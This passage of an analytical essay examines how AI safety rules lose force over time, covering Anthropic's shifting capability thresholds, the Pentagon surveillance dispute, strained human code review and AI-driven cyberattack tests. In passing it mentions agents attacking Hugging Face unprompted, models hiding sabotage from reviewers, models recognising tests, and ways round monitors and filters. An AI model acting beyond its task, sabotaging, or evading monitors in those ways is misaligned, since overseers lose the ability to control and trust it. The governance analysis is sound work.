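McCann, of the company Mashin, argues that more filters can't solve this in general. McCann bases this on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, such as complying with a policy. McCann instead proposes routing every action through a single checkpoint that either permits or refuses it.

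The theorem doesn't support everything McCann concludes from it. A monitor doesn't have to predict everything an arbitrary program might do, since it can examine the next action and block it if its safety is unclear. The checkpoint would help because every action would have to pass through it. But if it checks only whether the agent may use the browser, the agent can still use the browser to send out the stolen records. Someone has to specify which uses of a permitted tool are forbidden, which is the difficult part of a usage policy.

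Usage policies also mostly judge what the customer is trying to do, which makes them hard to apply when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If a customer's agent did the same during an innocent task, it would be unclear who had violated a ban on using the model for hacking. Companies can rewrite these policies faster than a legislature can amend a law, and Anthropic added guidance on agents to its own in 2025, but new wording doesn't settle who is responsible for such an action.

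A system can also break a broad rule while passing every check on its individual decisions. Researchers at Santander's AI lab describe such a case in lending. In de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, AI agents lower an applicant's credit score when they are less certain about it:

score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty

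Here *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose two people both have a true creditworthiness of 700, which the agents estimate correctly, and *λ* is 2. The first has a long credit record and an uncertainty of 10, so she scores 680. The second has a short record and an uncertainty of 30, so he scores 640. With a cutoff of 660, only the first gets the loan. Each agent passes a check that it treats people with equal scores equally, yet the bank turns away a whole group of equally reliable borrowers.

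The example shows that a check on single decisions can miss a harm that appears only in the total. The lab presents this as a problem of many agents acting together, but the example would work with just one agent. The same problem arises with surveillance.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disputed how the military could use Anthropic's models. The company refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted its contracts to allow all lawful purposes.

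Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He added that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The same day, Amodei answered that Anthropic could not agree. He argued that where mass surveillance was still legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, he said, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. On weapons, he argued that current models were not reliable enough.

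The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then sued.

Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance, but they meant different things by it. The department meant whatever surveillance the law already prohibits. A contract on those terms inherits every gap in surveillance law, including gaps that open after the parties sign it.

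OpenAI's agreement with the department, announced within hours of the break with Anthropic, permitted all lawful purposes and described its limits on surveillance largely by reference to existing law. Critics quickly asked about purchased data. In early March, OpenAI announced added wording that ruled out deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data. The addition would have had little purpose if existing law had clearly prohibited such tracking.

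The department reasonably objected that elected officials are supposed to decide what the military and intelligence agencies may do, and that a supplier that sets stricter limits is making public policy without a vote. Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to sell a particular service. That reply is weaker if a few companies supply all the best models, because their refusals then have much the same effect as a law.

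SB 53, a state law, defines catastrophic risk to exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government," so it does not require developers to plan for such risks.

### When lawful purchases add up

Amodei's argument about purchased data depends on a claim about labor. An agency may lawfully buy one record of a phone's location or millions of them, along with shopping and browsing histories. For a long time, the labor needed to connect these records protected most people, because nobody would pay for it except in important cases.

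Software can make profiling people much cheaper. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to build a profile of one person. Profiling 100 million people would take a billion hours, or about 500,000 analysts working for a year. If software can do the same work for a dollar a profile, it would cost $100 million. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would show a similar contrast. The law permits exactly what it did before, but a practical limit that made the permission fairly harmless is gone.

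The Supreme Court has not fully accepted the objection that adding up lawful acts can't produce an unlawful one. On that view, a detective who may read ten public records may also read ten million. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices suggested in separate opinions that tracking a car by satellite for four weeks could invade privacy, even though watching it on a single trip would not. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, partly because such tracking had become so cheap and complete.

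But *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled a phone company to hand over, and the Court called its decision narrow. Federal agencies have continued to buy similar data on the view that a purchase is not a search. Also, if ten records are acceptable and ten million are not, somebody has to set a limit in between, and that limit may later need adjusting too.

Ordinary databases could match phone numbers and addresses long before today's models existed. AI extends this problem to material that once needed a human reader, such as messages, photographs and posts under different names. Amodei's argument is convincing as a description of drift, since the same permission now allows much greater intrusion. Amodei didn't claim or show that buying the data is illegal.

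### Human review when the work outgrows the reviewers

People often propose human review as a solution to problems like these. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Anthropic lists code review among the ways to keep AI systems from sabotaging the company that runs them. Such provisions assume that reviewers have time to understand what they are reviewing.

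The best evidence on what happens when reviewers run short of time comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

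The researchers estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Actual output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but some of that rise may have had other causes.

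The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left at least one comment on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

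These percentages don't show how much work the reviewers were doing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review and 39 received written comments. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, of which roughly 99 had no human review and 65 received comments. People were commenting on about two thirds more changes, but the number with no human review still grew ninefold.

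Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if careless review had let more faulty code through. In the week or two after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes also received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to review than other changes of the same size, so reviewers were not simply approving them.

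This is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to worse software. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch. But He and colleagues caution that the reversal rate does not capture many defects, security incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favorable setting, with generous budgets and many new projects. And developers reverse a change only after noticing that something is wrong, so sabotage that a model successfully hid would not change the reversal rate.

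People who use coding agents also review individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. In a separate analysis, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

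A high approval rate may reflect mostly harmless requests rather than careless review. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Still, if a rule only requires a human to approve each action, a reflexive approval would satisfy it as well as a careful one.

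### Would broader wording help?

A rule can avoid fixed categories by using a broad standard, such as "reasonable oversight", and letting its meaning develop. The word "meaningful" in SB 53 could work this way. Without any amendment to the law, a court might find that a person who approved ten of an agent's actions a day exercised meaningful oversight but that a person who approved a thousand did not.

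Broad wording reduces drift but makes conversion easier, as Hacker's account of vague rules predicts. Somebody has to decide what is reasonable or material, and under most AI rules the developer decides first. Google, for example, took a narrow view of what counted as a meaningful update to Deep Think. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its policy, which calls for a "strong argument" for safety and leaves the method open. The company warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's."

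The loss of clarity also makes violations harder to prove. If xAI's framework had required "reasonable honesty" instead of setting a numerical limit on lying, critics would have had to argue about how honest a coding model needs to be. Such a standard may also lead cautious companies to do more than it requires while letting careless ones claim that minimal effort is reasonable.

Courts usually make broad standards clearer over time, because each decision gives the next company an example to compare itself with. That process needs public cases, but SB 53 is less than a year old, and the summaries of internal risk that might show what companies treat as reasonable are confidential.

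A drafter can combine the two approaches by adding a definite minimum to a broad standard. Anthropic's policy does this for internal models. The company judges which of them pose significantly greater risk, but any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. The minimum still depends on how its terms are interpreted. A company that had one employee approve an agent's experiments each morning could argue that the research was not fully autonomous, even if the employee had no time to read them.

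## Capability thresholds when the tests stop giving clear answers

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, and someone has to decide whether a given model has it. Companies can seldom test the ability directly, because it would be reckless to have a model help build a biological weapon or replace the research staff for a year. They instead test easier tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should also be able to do.

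Some capability tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability but not that it has one. Suppose a company writes programming problems that any model capable of automating AI research ought to solve. If a model fails them despite its testers' best efforts, it can't automate AI research, and the company can do without the stronger safeguards. If it passes, the company can't rule the ability out, but the model may just be good at programming problems.

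Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version, from 2023, had relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin for further scaling. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, explaining that fixed tests could miss new risks and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make many attempts and counting the best one. A model that fails a test run without such techniques may still have the ability being tested.

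### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers show how a test like this loses its value. Say there is a 10 percent chance, before any testing, that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability passes the test 98 percent of the time. At first, only 5 percent of models without the ability pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

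P(dangerous | fails) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

P(dangerous | passes) = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

So a failure is reassuring and a pass is alarming. Two years later, harmless models have become so good at programming that 90 percent of them pass too:

P(dangerous | passes) = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 11%

Although the threshold and the test haven't changed, a pass now barely shifts the estimate of whether a model has crossed the threshold. A failure would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails.

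When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the rule's effect depends on what the company assumes. If the company treats every passed test as a crossed threshold, the rule becomes stricter, and harmless models end up with heavy safeguards. If it waits for proof of danger, the chance that the trigger fires when it should (*T* in the formula for protective force) falls.

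Harder tests help for a while. By August 2026, models scored too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to distinguish between them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A newer Anthropic test, CoBench, asks a model to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, reports that an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on CoBench, and that Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

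The size of that gap depends a good deal on which problems the testers keep. CoBench leaves out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already solve reliably. If those had made up half of the original set (a share invented for illustration), and Model 2 could solve them too, it would have scored about 81 percent on the whole set. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which weakens the evidence from any test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

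When the tests don't give a clear answer, the company has to rely on argument and on the opinions of people who use the model. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It based part of its case on a survey of employees, in which it counted one missing answer as a no. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey "provide[d] little evidence" because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

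A small sample alone can make a staff survey inconclusive. If a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job and all of them say no, as many as 18 percent of all its researchers could still think it could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The survey would also measure what people believe about the model rather than what it can do.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because of evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. This is good evidence that Anthropic judged correctly, but the company didn't have it when making the decision.

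### From two levels to one

Most of this has happened to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company added it in October 2024 because AI that speeds up AI development could bring advances faster than anyone could evaluate them. It has rewritten the threshold four times since.

| Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
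| March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, explicitly of progress in overall AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling that shows up in the overall pace, or that Anthropic expects, and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

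Anthropic described the March 2025 split as a clarification, and that seems fair. No model was close enough for the threshold to have drifted, and having two levels let the company attach different safeguards to each. The lower level was also easier to picture, since most research managers know what a new hire does. But in the same update, the company dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level before it had models at the current one. It said that thresholds don't come in neat groups and that it would reconsider the full list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. After that, nothing required the company to have a harder test ready when the existing ones stopped giving clear answers.

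On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower AI R&D threshold, AI R&D-4. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. The threshold's text had not changed in the ten months since it was written, but the models had, so this is drift in the strict sense.

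Anthropic partly fixed this problem without changing the policy's text. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Opus 4.6 therefore got much of the scrutiny that the threshold would have required, even though Anthropic had determined that the model hadn't crossed it.

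Five days earlier, OpenAI had faced nearly the same situation with hacking and made the opposite assumption. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out.

OpenAI's default seems safer, because a wrong guess leads to some unnecessary safeguards rather than a missed danger. In practice the label had less effect than it might have, because OpenAI then decided that one of the safeguards listed for High models didn't apply. Anthropic declined to apply the label but did much of the work it would have required. Harder tests can also measure hacking ability more clearly, because a model either breaks into a well-defended network or it doesn't, and OpenAI was able to conclude by September that its model Astra had reached Critical. No one has a comparable test for whether a model can double the pace of research.

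Anthropic replaced its whole policy two weeks after saying that AI R&D-4, the capability level for entry-level research, had become hard to rule out. The new policy dropped both that level and the company's commitment to pause. Under the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the AI R&D threshold through its own abilities only if it could replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.

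The new wording sets a much higher threshold than the 2025 wording. By August, according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers thought AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. If the 2025 wording had still applied, the company might have been preparing for its models to cross the threshold, but under the new wording it could point out that senior researchers were still irreplaceable.

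Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it prefers to ask for strong arguments about safety. It also kept a duty similar to the old one but changed what triggers it. The policy now calls for a case against sabotage when a company relies heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on their own. A company can observe how much access it has given a model more easily than it can judge whether the model equals a junior researcher, so this part of the rewrite repaired drift, while the part about automated research moved the threshold.

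### What counts as doubling

A model can also meet the current threshold by speeding up AI progress. Readers of the February text pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic said it meant capabilities.

A footnote to the policy works through an example in which developers use three times as much compute each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup" per year, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' worth into one, so the threshold in this example is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scaleup in a year. In general, if the baseline multiplies effective compute by *G* each year, the threshold is *G*².

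Now suppose AI doubles every researcher's productivity, which doubles the speed of algorithmic progress while compute grows as before. In a year, algorithms become nine times as efficient instead of three times, and compute triples, for a combined 27-fold gain. This is the baseline's ninefold gain raised to the power 1.5, so progress is 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. That is probably an overestimate because, as Anthropic notes, doubling inputs doesn't necessarily double progress.

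Anthropic said on its policy page that the April edits did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, meant to reflect its underlying intent. Clarifying the threshold before anyone needed to apply it was useful, because an ambiguous trigger invites conversion, in which a rule is reinterpreted without being rewritten. But Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet, so anyone who had understood the February text the other way would see the edits as raising the threshold.

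The baseline had also changed by July. The February text compared progress with a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. This prevents a burst of spending on chips from triggering a threshold meant to detect AI doing research, but it can also make the threshold considerably harder to reach. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year on some scale until 2024, then at 15 for three generations of models for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Doubling the later rate would require 30 points a year, compared with 20 under the February baseline.

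The 8 July revision also covered a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI assistance doubled it again. The overall pace is unchanged, although half of the progress now depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and that the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing progress. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

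The argument is reasonable as long as the shortage lasts. If it ended, the pace could double within months, and Anthropic would need safeguards for a much faster world almost immediately. The policy allows for this, since the threshold also applies when Anthropic *expects* a doubling, but this helps only if the company foresees the end of the shortage. The July edit raised the threshold relative to at least one natural reading of the old text. It's hard to call the edit a repair of drift, because the April wording would have captured AI's growing role if Anthropic had read it that way.

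Mowshowitz thought the new wording was harder to parse but fine, and objected more to the habit of revising. He expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way around it. He would rather companies accept the consequences even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a model may be close to crossing a threshold.

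Anthropic can answer that it has always called the policy a living document and that it logs every change with a reason, which is more than most companies do. But the timing still supports Mowshowitz, because the July revision took effect one week before the date by which, outside reviewers later concluded, the threshold may have been crossed.

### A factor of 1.97

That date was 15 July, the cutoff for Anthropic's second Risk Report, which it published in August. The company estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going.

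METR saw an unredacted copy and much other private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

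Nobody can measure AI progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is only one part of that progress, ran from 2 to 50. The threshold also requires judging whether the doubling plausibly comes in large part from automation. A numerical limit helped outsiders catch xAI because anyone could look up the model's score on a public test. The doubling threshold looks equally precise, but its inputs are mostly estimates.

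Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The threshold requires a harder comparison, between the actual pace and what it would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

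In the August report, Anthropic wrote that it worries most about a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective scaleup within a year. By comparison, 81-fold is small, and the company described the threshold as a "potential early warning", not as evidence that the danger had arrived. This fits poorly with the July policy, which suggests that it may be sensible to add *earlier* thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Anthropic had an earlier threshold until February. If the remaining one is only a warning, the policy has no separate threshold for the danger itself.

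### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and the next changes came in its prospectus, the document in which companies must warn investors about risks. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it disclosed that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

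The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The determination fits the wording of the policy, which covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. In this respect the rule worked better than a test would have. Anthropic called benchmark results "lagging indicators" in the filing. By the time they show faster progress, the research behind them is finished. A trigger based on those results would always come late, and the company had just admitted that it had noticed one acceleration only afterward.

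However, nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate the finding. The company hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The finding also appears in a prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to overstate risks, and investors may hear "our AI is about to start improving itself" as a selling point. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's caution that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing. Still, the determination brings Anthropic criticism and extra scrutiny, so it is unlikely to be only marketing. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, attacked the company for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

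Meeting the threshold has fairly modest consequences. The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to have in place by then, some of which it finished early. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, which it had intended to match all the participants in its public bug bounty. Other measures are ongoing, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems.

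The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether the November determination triggered this requirement. Anthropic based the determination on future models and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. But its 10 November filing dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR has been reviewing the reports anyway. A stricter commitment requires Anthropic to delay development until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained. It applies only if Anthropic will "imminently develop" such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, a condition that is hard to meet in a close race.

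In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Ghosts in the Machine had reported that the company might rewrite the policy, but version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also described several voluntary steps by the company as a start toward following such rules.

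### Replacing a scarce specialist

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026. The previous threshold, in place since March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. The current threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier. A model meets it only if it would let a well-funded team design and deploy, from start to finish, a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon must also be capable of doing at least as much harm as COVID-19.

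Suppose a state program already employs such a specialist, and a model cuts the work from ten years to four. This is a substantial uplift by almost any standard, but it isn't a substitution, because the program still needs its specialist. So the old wording would probably cover this model, and the new wording probably wouldn't.

The revision made a vague threshold clearer and narrower. Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern", and this reason has some merit. "Substantially" has no natural cutoff, and a model that makes every biologist somewhat faster would eventually qualify without making a pandemic much more likely. Mowshowitz also cares most about people doing what they previously couldn't do at all, and he considers substitution a reasonable main scenario, but he worries that the company will now look only at that path.

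Moving the threshold did not make it much easier to test. No company can run the whole process as an experiment, so Anthropic relies on trials of how much a model helps people with ordinary biology, comparisons with experts, and the experts' impressions. Mowshowitz thought that the evidence on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked a lot like uplift, and that the company had explained some of it away by pointing to the model's weak strategic judgment. He also noted that Anthropic had put very strict filters on everything biological. If Anthropic applies those filters whether or not it decides a model has crossed the threshold, moving the threshold reduces protection less than the wording suggests.

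The revised policy guards against drift by comparing what a team can do with the new model to what it could do in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023. Because this baseline stays fixed, small gains from each generation add up until they reach the threshold. If the policy compared each model with last year's instead, each gain might be too small to count.

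## Safeguards that stay the same while attackers and rival models improve

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, people's safety depends on the safeguards it then applies. The company can run those safeguards exactly as its policy describes while the share of harm they stop, *S* in the formula for protective force, keeps falling. Attackers may get better at defeating the safeguards, or they may switch to another model that lacks them and can do the same work. A better filter helps against skilled attackers but does almost nothing to stop them from switching.

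### What a named attacker can do

Security standards often name the attackers they are meant to keep out. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND, an American research organization, designed this level to stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. It compared such an attacker to about 100 professionals working for a year with up to $10 million. If AI agents can do part of those professionals' work, the same budget pays for a much stronger operation. A company that met the standard and kept the same controls could then be vulnerable to the attacker the standard names. Anthropic partly allows for this by asking developers to prepare for the strongest plausible attackers.

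Standards also leave out some attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the security standard for its most capable models had to stop. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of making a model ignore its restrictions, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. Anthropic made this change openly, but the exclusion can grow without another edit. If AI lets ordinary employees carry out thefts that once took rare skill, and those employees then count as sophisticated, the exclusion will cover more people than it originally did.

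The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how fast their ability to carry out cyberattacks is changing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

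The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger controls and, unlike earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest flagship models broke into it in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

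| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released the two successful models about two and a half months apart, and in that time the cost of breaking the same defenses fell by about 60 percent. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

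The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A typical run lasted 15 hours, which might have given a real team time to notice. The test is good evidence of how much a network's fixed controls can withstand by themselves, but weaker evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

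### Old weaknesses, found faster

Attackers don't need new tricks to make an old defense weaker. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI will probably not change what hostile groups want but will make them faster and more efficient and let them work at larger scale. The effect of scale is easy to calculate. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts, someone who tries once has a 1 percent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times has a chance of

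1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One hundred attempts at $168 each would cost $16,800. The defense still stops any single attempt as well as it ever did. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it exaggerates the danger if they all fail for the same reason or if defenders notice the early ones.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But it found that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The AI tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last.

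By November, a security standard apparently still protected organizations that followed it completely almost as well as before. But many organizations follow their standards incompletely, which used to do them little harm. Within minutes, attackers can now find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

This is compatible with the Zero Energy result a week later because the two findings concern different attackers. The NCSC was describing people who used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, and whose tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The institute was testing some of the strongest models with the filters off. The November reassurance is likely to hold only until ordinary attackers can get something as capable as GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards.

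On the day the test was published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. A company whose policy allows two weeks for urgent fixes could meet its own deadline every time and still be too slow.

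### When a rule names a technique

Some rules require a specific method of protection. For example, a policy might require staff to encrypt a model's weights with a particular algorithm. An auditor can check this easily, but the protection lasts only until someone can break the algorithm.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed" (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

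If the flaws were always there, a rule requiring one of these algorithms might look like a rule that never worked. But encryption protects a secret for as long as no attacker knows how to break it. The rule did its job while the flaw was unknown, and it became less reliable when AI made such flaws easier to find. That is drift, although the algorithm hasn't changed any more than the rule has. (An intelligence agency could have found the same flaws years ago and kept quiet. In that case the rule was weaker all along, and outsiders had no way to know.)

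Most of the loss of protection has yet to happen, because Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the encryption flaws their models found. The companies cautioned that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive ...", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the main danger is to a limited number of valuable secrets.

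The secrecy makes rules harder to update, because someone whose policy names an algorithm can't tell whether it is affected. They can switch to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These rest on different mathematics, and the companies say they are unaffected. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the flaws, need months to replace the technique. They had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but moved it up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Replacing the technique also doesn't protect encrypted files that somebody has already copied and can keep until they are able to read them.

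### How much time a safeguard buys

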